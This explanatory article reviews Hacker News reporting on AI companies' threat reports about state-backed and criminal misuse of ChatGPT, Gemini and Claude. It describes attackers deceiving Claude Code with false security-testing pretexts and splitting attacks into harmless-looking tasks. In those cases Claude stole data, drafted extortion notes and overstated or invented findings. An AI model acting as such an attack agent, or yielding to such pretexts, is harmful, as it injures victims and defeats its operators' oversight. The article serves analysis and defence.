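# Ravie Lakshmanan's reporting on AI companies' disclosures of state-backed misuse

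## The reporter, the news site and the companies' threat reports

Ravie Lakshmanan is a journalist who covers cybersecurity for The Hacker News, an online trade publication for security professionals. The site has followed AI companies' threat reports since February 2024. In these reports, the companies describe people they caught misusing their models and how the companies responded. The security industry calls such people threat actors, a term for any person or group that carries out or attempts a cyberattack, fraud or covert propaganda. Some threat actors work for governments. The reports can be long, and the one that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in September 2026 has 154 pages. Many people will only read about these cases in a news summary.

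### Lakshmanan and The Hacker News

Lakshmanan says in an undated biography that he studied computer science at the Amrita School of Engineering and worked as a programmer for Infosys and the investment bank Goldman Sachs before taking a dual master's degree in journalism and computer science at Columbia University. He then reported on financial technology and cryptocurrencies for *Financial Planning* and built news software for Scroll.in. The biography also lists a second job as an analyst of open-source intelligence and disinformation at Logically, which may be out of date. He covered AI-assisted crime well before he covered chatbots. The Next Web's *All Articles By Ravie Lakshmanan* includes a story from about 2019 on fraudsters who faked a chief executive's voice and got a manager to transfer $243,000.

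Mohit Kumar founded The Hacker News on 1 November 2010. It is a different site from Hacker News, the link-sharing forum of the investment firm Y Combinator. According to its *About* page, The Hacker News has 50 million readers a year, from heads of corporate security to hobbyists, and 70% of its visitors come from North America and Europe. By 2026 it had more than 5.7 million followers on social media. It calls itself independent, and it sells advertising to the industry it covers. Lakshmanan's article for the site, *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026), ran under a banner from the security company Wiz that linked to a Claude security guide.

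There is no sign that the banner affected the article, but alarm about AI attacks benefits businesses at several points along the chain, including the AI companies. Microsoft's first report on the subject promoted its Copilot for Security, and Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced new findings on attackers together with a Google defence product. This commercial interest is a reason to check the companies' claims, but only a weak reason to disbelieve them.

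The articles follow the companies' reports closely and appear soon after them. The Hacker News' *Microsoft, OpenAI Warn of Nation-State Hackers Weaponizing AI for Cyber Attacks* (2024) appeared on the day the two companies published, and Microsoft had shared its report with the site. Every quotation in that article comes from Microsoft or OpenAI. Lakshmanan's *OpenAI Blocks 20 Global Malicious Campaigns Using AI for Cybercrime and Disinformation* (2024) appeared the day after OpenAI's report and added research from the security company Sophos on political emails tailored to each recipient. Neither article quotes victims. That is normal for a news summary, but it means the articles mostly repeat what the companies knew and leave out what they missed.

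### How a threat report comes about

OpenAI's first leads came from Microsoft, which already tracked more than 300 threat actors, including 160 nation-state actors and 50 ransomware groups, and knew many of the servers and online identities they used. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that the company collected activity from this infrastructure and passed it to OpenAI, which could then look for abuse of its platform. OpenAI also finds leads itself. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes how several internal teams use the company's models to pursue leads, study how adversaries use the platform and assess their goals.

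The investigators then group accounts that seem to belong to the same people and work out what the group wanted from the model. Microsoft sorted the requests into nine types. "LLM-informed reconnaissance", for example, means asking a large language model about a technology or a possible target. Other types cover help with scripts, phishing messages and ways to avoid detection. The list was meant to give companies a common vocabulary, and Microsoft worked with MITRE to add the new types to MITRE's standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anthropic labels each threat actor with GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and a number.

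The next step is attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, which usually rests on overlaps with known activity. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) tied accounts to two Chinese groups because the accounts used infrastructure related to those groups. The Hacker News covered those bans, among others, in *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025). An overlap is evidence of a connection but doesn't establish identity, since groups can share servers or copy one another's methods. Companies choose their verbs to reflect this. Anthropic reported that its GTG-20006 "shares" methods with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group, which is a more careful claim than saying the two are the same.

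Security companies add to the confusion by each choosing their own names for the groups they track. For example, the Russian military intelligence unit that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard is also known as APT28 and Fancy Bear. Articles in The Hacker News usually give the aliases, which helps readers connect a new case with older ones.

Once satisfied, the company can disable the accounts, end a service or restrict access. Some users come back, including an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that OpenAI described in October 2025. The company may also tell others what it found. Microsoft promised to notify any AI provider whose service a threat actor was using and to share relevant data so that the provider could check the finding independently. Such data can include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that let defenders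 recognise an attack.

Publishing is the companies' last step, and their reports cover only part of their work on misuse. Microsoft called its five groups a "sample", chosen because the industry most needed to track their techniques. OpenAI committed to informing the public "when warranted". Anthropic (2025), whose August report came from a dedicated threat intelligence team, offered "several recent examples". A rise in published cases from one report to the next may therefore reflect more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more, and outsiders cannot separate these causes. OpenAI also conceded in 2024 that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse.

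### What a company can and cannot see

The company's best evidence is what its users asked for and what the model answered, but it has to infer their purpose. Much of the hedging in the 2024 reports comes from this gap. OpenAI described content as "likely" for phishing campaigns because it could see a draft email but not whether it reached an inbox. In the report that Lakshmanan covered that October, Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman of OpenAI wrote that threat actors mostly used the models in an "intermediate phase", after they had acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they released finished malware or posts.

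The effects of propaganda are easier to track than those of hacking, because the posts are public, while the traces of a break-in are on the victim's machines. OpenAI could check that none of the election-related networks in its October 2024 report had drawn viral engagement or a lasting audience. It also knew that one suspected Chinese group's phishing emails had failed, but those emails had targeted OpenAI's own employees.

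An AI company can see more of an attack when the attacker delegates more of it to the company's model. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction, and an attacker who works through one leaves much of the attack in the company's records. *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* (The Hacker News, 2025) could therefore quote a count of at least 17 targeted organisations and ransom demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000, though even here the demands don't prove that anyone paid. Claude also carried out attacks in Anthropic's next big case, which The Hacker News covered in *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic's AI to Launch Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

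A company's threat reports can also miss misuse of rival models. A February 2025 article on The Hacker News' *Influence Operations* page covered accounts that had used ChatGPT to help develop a suspected Chinese surveillance tool. The tool reportedly ran on Meta's Llama, so the people OpenAI had banned could carry on without ChatGPT. In the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI called itself "only one part" of the world of AI and welcomed Google's and Anthropic's reports for filling in more of the picture. By October, OpenAI was finding a growing number of threat actors who seemed to use several models, including one operation that had ChatGPT write prompts for other companies' video generators. Google's reports are broader, covering misuse of "other non-Google tools" as well as of its Gemini models.

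The hardest thing to see is uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, in speed, scale or depth. A log of prompts doesn't show what the attacker would have achieved without AI. When OpenAI concluded in February 2024 that GPT-4 gave hackers only limited, incremental help beyond what ordinary tools offered, it relied on earlier tests with outside security experts. The banned accounts' activity was consistent with those tests but did not measure uplift.

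### State-backed groups, criminals and influence operations

Microsoft's 2024 principles distinguish three kinds of adversary. State-backed groups are those that investigators believe work for or with a government, and the long-running ones are called advanced persistent threats, or APTs. They often engage in espionage. The North Korean group Emerald Sleet, for example, posed as universities and charities to get experts to comment on foreign policy. Criminal syndicates want money. The third kind, which Microsoft calls "advanced persistent manipulators", runs influence operations, which are covert efforts to sway opinion through fake accounts or disguised content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these operations by deception about who is speaking or why, which excludes a government that argues its case openly.

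An influence operation can belong to a state, a business or both. The Hacker News' *OpenAI, Meta, and TikTok Crack Down on Covert Influence Campaigns, Some AI-Powered* (2024) covered five operations from China, Iran, Israel and Russia. A commercial company, STOIC, ran the Israeli one. A year later Anthropic found a service that ran 100 fake personas on Facebook and X, apparently for paying clients in different countries. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic, the activity looked like state-affiliated campaigns and nobody knew who was behind it.

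Some hacking operations are also hard to classify as state-backed. One of the GTGs in Lakshmanan's September 2026 article is a Chinese-speaking operation, probably based in Hunan province, whose members include undergraduates. It collected material in line with Beijing's priorities, but that doesn't establish that anyone in government asked for it. "Chinese-speaking" is a much weaker label than "Chinese state-sponsored".

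The mixture matters most when a company gives a total, because a single figure for "AI-enabled attacks" can't mean much when it covers such different actors and activities. The "more than 20 operations" OpenAI reported in October 2024 included a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard that researched industrial control equipment. They also included Bet Bot, a network that chatted to users on X and sent them links to gambling sites. Anthropic's 2026 report ranged more widely, covering state-sponsored groups, criminals, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals.

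### The reports and the main articles

OpenAI followed its February 2024 statement with reports in May and October 2024 and in February, June and October 2025. In August 2026 it published a report on a single case, a Russian campaign to promote a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Anthropic's spring 2025 report described cases from March 2025, and the company published more reports in August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) produces Google's reports. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out on 8 September, after a report in May, and another edition followed on 16 November.

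The table lists The Hacker News' main articles on reports from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Copies of the site's articles often circulate without a byline, so the last column names Lakshmanan only for the two articles with a confirmed byline.

| Date | Headline | Company | Main claim | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Feb 2024 | *Microsoft, OpenAI Warn of Nation-State Hackers Weaponizing AI for Cyber Attacks* | Microsoft, OpenAI | Five state-backed groups tried out chatbots; no novel attacks | The Hacker News |
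| 31 May 2024 | *OpenAI, Meta, and TikTok Crack Down on Covert Influence Campaigns, Some AI-Powered* | OpenAI | Five influence operations cut off | The Hacker News |
| 10 Oct 2024 | *OpenAI Blocks 20 Global Malicious Campaigns Using AI for Cybercrime and Disinformation* | OpenAI | More than 20 operations disrupted; no breakthroughs | Lakshmanan |
| 22 Feb 2025 | *OpenAI Bans Accounts Misusing ChatGPT for Surveillance and Influence Campaigns* | OpenAI | ChatGPT helped develop a suspected Chinese surveillance tool | The Hacker News |
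| 1 May 2025 | *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas in Global Influence Campaign* | Anthropic | Claude decided when fake accounts should comment, like or share | The Hacker News |
| 9 June 2025 | *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian and Chinese Hacker Groups* | OpenAI | Hackers used ChatGPT for malware and research | The Hacker News |
| Aug 2025 | *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* | Anthropic | One actor used Claude to target at least 17 organisations | The Hacker News |
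| 14 Nov 2025 | *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic's AI to Launch Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* | Anthropic | State-sponsored hackers had Claude carry out attacks | The Hacker News |
| 11 Sept 2026 | *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* | Anthropic | AI has closed the gap between state-backed groups and individuals | Lakshmanan |

The coverage of Google's and OpenAI's 2026 reports comes from other trade outlets. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summed up Google's September findings for SecurityWeek, and two days later Lakshmanan quoted Anthropic saying nearly the same thing. Agreement between two companies with different users is some evidence for the finding, though they may have been watching some of the same people. Google went further in November, when it gave the new *GTIG AI Threat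 Tracker* the subtitle *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

OpenAI's October 2026 report covered older methods as much as new ones. Antoniuk's (2026) article for The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, described a fake research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help run. Much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local staff, who apparently did not know who they were working for.

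## State groups using chatbots as assistants

In the early threat reports, state-backed groups mostly used chatbots for ordinary office and programming tasks, such as looking things up, improving their English and fixing code. People still carried out the attacks. The groups asked for help with most stages of an attack, from choosing targets to working inside a network after a break-in.

### The first disclosure

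On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-backed groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The table combines what the two companies reported about each group's requests.

| Group | Research | Phishing and language | Code | Hiding and work after a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (Russia) | Satellite communications, radar imaging | None reported | Basic scripts for handling files and data | None reported |
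| Emerald Sleet (North Korea) | Think tanks and experts on North Korea; publicly known software flaws | Drafts of phishing emails | Basic scripts, web technologies | None reported |
| Crimson Sandstorm (Iran) | None reported | Emails posing as a development agency or aimed at prominent feminists | App and web development | Ways for malware to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon (China) | Companies, security tools, software flaws | Translations and messages to targets | Writing and debugging scripts | Commands for deeper access to a system |
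| Salmon Typhoon (China) | Intelligence agencies, notable people, other hacking groups | Translations of technical papers | Fixing coding errors | Ways to hide running programs |

Many of the requests matched the groups' usual work. Microsoft thought Forest Blizzard's satellite and radar questions might relate to the war in Ukraine, and Emerald Sleet wanted help finding experts to approach under its false identities. Salmon Typhoon used the model much like a search engine, apparently to test how well it handled sensitive topics. The model declined the group's request for code that looked malicious.

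The Hacker News quoted Microsoft as calling language support "a natural feature of LLMs." Microsoft expected it to attract groups that rely on false messages tailored to a target's job and contacts.

Neither company had found a significant or novel attack that used a language model. OpenAI's finding of "limited, incremental" help was about GPT-4, a model from March 2023. The finding is now useful mainly as a baseline for later cases.

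### A larger sample from Google

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) covered government-backed groups from more than 20 countries. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. Google matched activity on Gemini with technical traces of groups it already tracked, and analysts then reviewed the prompts with help from a language model. This method is likely to miss groups that Google wasn't already tracking.

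Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini, and Google saw more than ten of them use it. The Hacker News' *AI for Cyber Operations* reported that one, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hacking groups' use, and it gave a total of more than 57 threat actors. Russian hacking groups used Gemini very little, but they may have preferred other models, so the ranking is weak evidence of which countries' hackers use AI the most.

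Google concluded that hackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". It compared chatbots to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made hacking toolkits that save skilled attackers time and help less skilled ones learn. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool* quoted Google as saying that AI lets attackers "move faster and at higher volume". Greater speed and volume can do harm even without a new technique, because a group that can write a larger number of convincing emails each day can approach more victims.

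### Research on targets

Much of the research concerned publicly available information. Iranian groups asked Gemini about jamming F-35 fighter jets and about Israel's missile defences, and APT42 looked up individual defence experts. Chinese groups researched the US military and American IT providers. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that accounts linked to the Chinese groups APT5 and APT15 had asked about US Special Operations Command, the locations of satellite ground terminals and the technology behind classified government networks.

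Chatbots can collect public material quickly but can't supply information they don't have. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that one user had asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another had asked who organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT did not identify the funders or the organisers. A third user, likely connected to a Chinese government entity, asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI could not confirm whether any government body had used such a system.

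By February 2026 Google could connect some research requests with later attacks. UNC6418, a group Google has not tied to any country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The Chinese group Temp.HEX compiled information on people in Pakistan and later included similar targets in a campaign, though Google saw no direct link between the research and the campaign. Research followed by an attack on the same or similar targets is stronger evidence of harm than prompts alone. The Hacker News (2026) listed both groups' research but left out the campaigns that followed.

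The article led with UNC2970, a North Korean group that overlaps with the better-known Lazarus Group. The group is known for Operation Dream Job, in which it approached people in the aerospace, defence and energy industries with fake job offers. It asked Gemini about major security and defence companies, particular technical jobs and their salaries. A real recruiter might ask the same questions, so investigators need to know who is asking.

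### Phishing and translation

APT42's requests became more ambitious between Google's two reports. In the first, the group had Gemini tailor text to a US defence organisation and translate messages into fluent English. In the second, it gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. Google also warned of "rapport-building phishing", in which a model helps an attacker hold a believable conversation with the target before the attacker sends any malware. People could once recognise many phishing emails by their awkward grammar, and Google expected models to remove most such clues.

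OpenAI's October 2025 report covered Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with a group the security company Proofpoint calls UNK_DropPitch, whose targets include Taiwan's semiconductor industry. At least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages, which is better evidence of a link than a shared language or time zone. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the account holders used ChatGPT to write phishing content in English, Chinese and Japanese.

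The typical email was short and polite and came from an invented academic, company employee or conference organiser. The hackers asked ChatGPT to adjust the tone, use regional vocabulary and mention specific institutions. ChatGPT improved their language, but they left implausible contact details in the signatures, which a careful recipient could notice.

Another likely Chinese operation, which OpenAI named VAGue Focus, posed as a consultancy in Turkey. Its operators had ChatGPT translate an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy, and offers to buy classified documents. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone received these offers. The operation was small, with nine X accounts and one website.

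### North Korean job applicants

UNC2970 posed as a recruiter, but other North Koreans applied for jobs themselves as part of a scheme to place IT workers at Western companies under false identities. Google found in its first report that one North Korean group had used Gemini to draft cover letters, research average salaries and ask about jobs on LinkedIn. It acknowledged that many of these topics would be common for any job seeker.

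By June 2025 OpenAI was describing a more organised process, in which the main operators used scripts that repeatedly prompted its models to write résumés for particular job descriptions, with invented careers and references. The operators also drafted advertisements for contractors, some of whom seemed to be in Africa. The contractors used ChatGPT for application questions, coding tests and questions asked in live interviews.

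To get hired, applicants also have to appear to be in the right country. The operators sought Americans to receive company laptops that someone elsewhere could control remotely, and they used ChatGPT to help write tools that kept the laptops awake. OpenAI could not determine the applicants' nationalities or how many people got jobs this way. It described the applicants' behaviour as "consistent with" the North Korean scheme, and The Hacker News kept that wording in its June article.

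Using ChatGPT at every step exposed the operators' whole process to OpenAI, which could then warn other companies about each part of it.

### Code and debugging

All of these reports describe coding help, much of it routine. Russian state-backed groups had Gemini convert publicly available malware into another programming language and add encryption to existing code. APT5 and APT15 wanted scripts to guess passwords on file servers and software to make a fleet of Android phones post and like content on social media. One actor in the same network also researched how to use a model to interpret network scan results and choose the next command, an early sign of interest in automated intrusions.

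In OpenAI's ScopeCreep case, a Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to improve a piece of malware one step at a time, opening a new account for each step. The developer then hid it in a fake copy of Crosshair X, an aiming aid for video games. The malware could steal passwords and login cookies from a victim's browser and alert the developer through Telegram.

Whenever the program crashed, ScopeCreep's developer pasted the error and the code into ChatGPT, which let OpenAI see the attacker's live servers. OpenAI had the hosting service remove the malicious copy and found no sign that it had spread widely. OpenAI gave no evidence that the developer worked for a government, so ScopeCreep shouldn't count as a state-backed case.

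OpenAI's October 2025 report covered three hacking clusters, and only the Chinese-language one showed clear signs of working for a state. A Russian-language malware developer seemed to be affiliated with criminals, since the accounts' users had posted evidence of their activities in a criminal Telegram channel. A set of Korean-language accounts overlapped with a campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea that the security company Trellix had described. OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity, whereas The Hacker News wrote that it "originated from North Korea". OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in Trellix's campaign.

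The people using the Chinese-language accounts wrote parts of their malware with ChatGPT. They discussed encryption in detail with the model but protected their traffic with a single fixed key, which is a basic weakness. OpenAI judged them "technically competent but unsophisticated".

Many of the Korean-language requests, such as how to convert a Chrome extension for Safari, would have been harmless from anyone else. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns across a user's activity instead of judging one request at a time. Some users disguised the purpose of their requests to get around safeguards, with mixed success. OpenAI found no novel capabilities in any of the three clusters, although a faulty sentence in The Hacker News' article stated the opposite.

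According to Google's February 2026 report, some state-backed groups used Gemini regularly. UNC795, a Chinese group, used it several days a week to fix code, do research and develop tools for break-ins, and also tried to build an AI tool for auditing code. APT41, another Chinese group, had Gemini explain the manuals of open-source tools. APT42 used it to work on a program to collect data from Google Maps and another to manage SIM cards.

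### After a break-in

Once inside a network, an intruder usually needs to reach other machines, gain more powerful permissions, copy data and stay hidden. Chinese groups asked Gemini about all of these. Google compared them to an IT administrator who wants to streamline or automate tasks, and some of their questions could have come from one, such as how to install an Outlook add-in on every computer in an organisation or how to upload large files to OneDrive.

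The evidence for this stage is weaker than for the others, because a question about managing a network doesn't show that the person has broken into one. In the Russian-language case of October 2025, OpenAI said that nobody had used its models to run the hacking tools, and that it could not verify what happened elsewhere. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) was more definite, reporting that threat actors were building AI into their work after break-ins, as well as into research and malware development.

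### Influence operations

OpenAI's 2025 reports also covered groups that used ChatGPT to write propaganda, and most of them reached few real people. Sneer Review, a likely Chinese operation, wrote both posts and the replies to them. It generated 220 comments for a smear campaign against the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch, and the campaign's main TikTok video displayed 199 comments. The operators also had ChatGPT write a performance review of their work, and the review closely matched what OpenAI saw online.

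OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. It put Sneer Review at the low end of Category 3, if its likes and views were real. A Philippine operation called High Five, which OpenAI linked to a marketing company, posted thousands of comments, mostly in support of President Ferdinand Marcos. Most of the comments got no reaction, and OpenAI placed the operation in Category 2.

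Uncle Spam, an operation from China, argued both for and against US tariffs and invented American veterans who criticised their government. Helgoland Bite, apparently from Russia, promoted the AfD party in Germany through an X account with more than 27,000 followers and a Telegram channel with 1,755 subscribers. Stop News, a Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban, published videos with an AI-generated newsreader. Its most popular video got 63,300 views, but its main X account had only 172 followers.

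A scam network, likely based in Cambodia, tried to make its text look less like AI output by asking ChatGPT to leave out em dashes or removing them by hand. People online had spent months discussing the dash as a sign of AI writing. The Hacker News called this one of the report's most interesting points. Propagandists can do the same, so punctuation is a poor way for outsiders to recognise text from either group.

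Google saw little change in how propagandists used Gemini between its January 2025 and February 2026 reports. Users in China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia produced satire and propaganda, including material for printed posters, but Google did not find the content in circulation. Bans have not ended the activity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) that the Israel-based organisation in OpenAI's August 2026 case used real researchers' names.

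### HONESTCUE and the attempt to copy Gemini

In most of these cases a person wrote the prompts, but HONESTCUE, malware that Google observed in September 2025, contains its own. When it runs, it requests code from Gemini that downloads and starts a second malicious program. Gemini's code runs in memory and leaves no file on the disk for a virus scanner to find. PROMPTFLUX, an earlier program, used a model to rewrite itself.

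The HONESTCUE malware appears in the same report as the state-backed groups, but Google has not linked it to any known threat actor. Google suspected that one person or a small group with modest skills was behind it, probably still testing the idea. Google's language about such malware has varied. In November 2025 it announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse" in which attackers deployed novel AI-enabled malware. Three months later it described the latest examples as proofs of concept and said they had not transformed the threat. Both can be true, since malware can be new and in use without being especially effective.

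The February report also described an attempt to copy Gemini's abilities. Someone sent the model more than 100,000 prompts on many kinds of tasks and tried to make it reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The answers could be used to train a rival model, a method known as distillation. The questions suggested the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

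The Hacker News' opening sentence listed model copying among the activities of "various hacking groups", but Google had attributed the attempts to private companies and researchers around the world and had seen none from the state-backed groups it tracks. The article also described an experiment in which the security company Praetorian trained a copy on a model's answers to 1,000 queries and reached 80.1% accuracy. The experiment shows that the method can work on a small scale, though copying a model as broad as Gemini is a much larger task.

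### From 2024 to early 2026

State-backed groups went from trying out chatbots to using them regularly. Microsoft had described much of the early activity as exploratory, but by late 2025 UNC795 was relying on Gemini throughout its attacks. The companies also had better evidence, as Google could now connect some prompts with real campaigns. The groups' aims were still largely espionage, theft and propaganda, and the companies did not find that chatbots had given the groups breakthrough capabilities in these cases.

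The change was uneven across countries. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in February 2026 that many governments still seemed to be working out where AI helped most, according to OODA Loop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*. By May, Google was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use.

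## AI agents that carry out attacks

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed attacks in which its Claude model carried out parts of the break-in, and The Hacker News reported the findings. People still set the goals but left much of the scanning, password collection and data theft to an agent. This went well beyond the "limited, incremental" help that OpenAI had described in 2024. The first two major cases involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write programs and run commands on a computer.

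### One criminal and at least 17 organisations

The first case, which Anthropic labelled GTG-2002, was extortion by an unidentified criminal. The Hacker News reported that the criminal targeted at least 17 organisations in July 2025, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described them only as "potentially" affected.

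Neither Anthropic nor The Hacker News linked the criminal to any government. The criminal wanted money and picked targets opportunistically from internet scans, though some of the victims would interest a spy. Anthropic's reconstruction of the criminal's instructions includes a request to communicate in Russian, which is at most a clue to the person's language.

Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking". The attacker describes a goal, and the agent works out the steps, runs them and reports back. In this case the criminal wrote a file of standing instructions for Claude Code to follow in every session. In it, the criminal described the work as security testing under official contracts and set out preferred methods and ways to rank targets. Claude still made many decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take.

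| Stage | What Claude Code did |
|---|---|
| Finding targets | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the weak ones by country and technology |
| Breaking in | Helped during live intrusions, picked out the most important machines and collected passwords |
| Avoiding detection | Altered an existing tool, disguised malicious programs as Microsoft software and suggested alternatives when a first attempt failed |
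| Stealing data | Extracted and organised records from victims including a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution |
| Extortion | Analysed the victims' finances, worked out ransoms and wrote the ransom notes |

The criminal threatened to publish victims' files rather than lock them, as ordinary ransomware does. Claude read the stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim might pay. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also wrote that some were higher. The ransom notes cited the victim's financial figures, number of employees and sector regulations, and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, with rising penalties. They appeared on the victims' machines when the machines started up.

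Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways to make money from each theft. The criminal could blackmail the organisation, sell the data or blackmail individuals who appeared in it. In one of Anthropic's examples, the plan for an organisation with donors suggested threatening to reveal their donations.

Anthropic labelled these examples "simulated", so they are its own reconstructions. They show the kind of work Claude did but not how often the criminal had to correct it. Anthropic later wrote that people in this operation were "very much" in the loop.

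Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical indicators with partners and began developing a classifier to flag similar activity. The same report described a case closer to espionage, in which a Chinese threat actor used Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecoms providers, government databases and agricultural systems. The Hacker News led with the extortion and mentioned that case as one item in a list.

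### Chinese espionage with human approval

Anthropic detected the second case, GTG-1002, in mid-September 2025 and announced it in November. Over ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The Hacker News reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers tried to break into about 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirmed only "a handful" of successes. The hackers stole sensitive data from four victims, according to The Verge Today's *Hackers china ai anthropic claude*.

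Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it was confident the Chinese government had sponsored the hackers, but its report doesn't explain why it was confident. In September 2026, Anthropic made a weaker claim, calling the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

The hackers built a framework around Claude Code that connected it to standard security-testing tools. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. This deception worked until the sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems.

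People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. They decided when to move from research to a break-in, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on the human part. The Verge Today quoted Anthropic's description of people at "a few critical chokepoints" saying things like "Yes, continue" and "Claude, are you sure?"

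Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. At its peak, Claude performed several operations a second, too many for someone typing each command. That is good evidence of automation but much weaker evidence for a particular percentage, and Anthropic did not explain how it counted. The figure also leaves out picking the targets and building the framework, which people did, and a short approval can matter more to an attack than hours of scanning.

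Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Investigators who rely on Claude's logs face the same problem, because a break-in recorded as successful may never have happened. The "handful" of break-ins that Anthropic confirmed is therefore a better measure of the campaign than the number of targets.

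Claude also kept detailed notes, which let the hackers resume work after a break. Anthropic saw signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams for longer operations. The campaign needed little new malware because most of its tools were freely available. The hackers' main technical work was connecting those tools to Claude.

### Doubts about the evidence

Several security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quoted Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. He expected existing defences to catch most of the freely available tools, so the practical effect "should likely be zero". Daniel Card called the announcement "marketing guff" but agreed that AI was "a super boost". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that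 Claude was hijacked to automate* reported that experts thought Anthropic had probably overstated the AI's independence and played down the human role.

Beaumont was right about the indicators, which would have let other organisations search their own systems for the same hackers and let researchers test the link to China. But they would not have settled the argument about autonomy, because a victim's records show which commands arrived, not whether a person or a model chose them. Anthropic's own logs could show that, but its report includes none of them.

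Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's technical questions. It had already conceded in its report that the hackers relied on existing tools and that Claude made things up, so the dispute is mainly about how much of the work people did. The claim that Claude carried out real intrusions is credible, but the 80 to 90% figure for Claude's share of the work is an estimate that nobody outside Anthropic can check.

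### Anthropic's cases in September 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described more cases and reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". In most of the operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. The hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

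Lakshmanan's article for The Hacker News singled out GTG-20006, the Russian operation that shares methods with Midnight Blizzard, and linked to a separate article about it. The group had agents check whether security products could detect its malware. If a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. Other agents set up phishing sites, sent the emails and watched for victims. The operators intervened mainly to improve the agents' instructions, though they also directed Claude during some break-ins.

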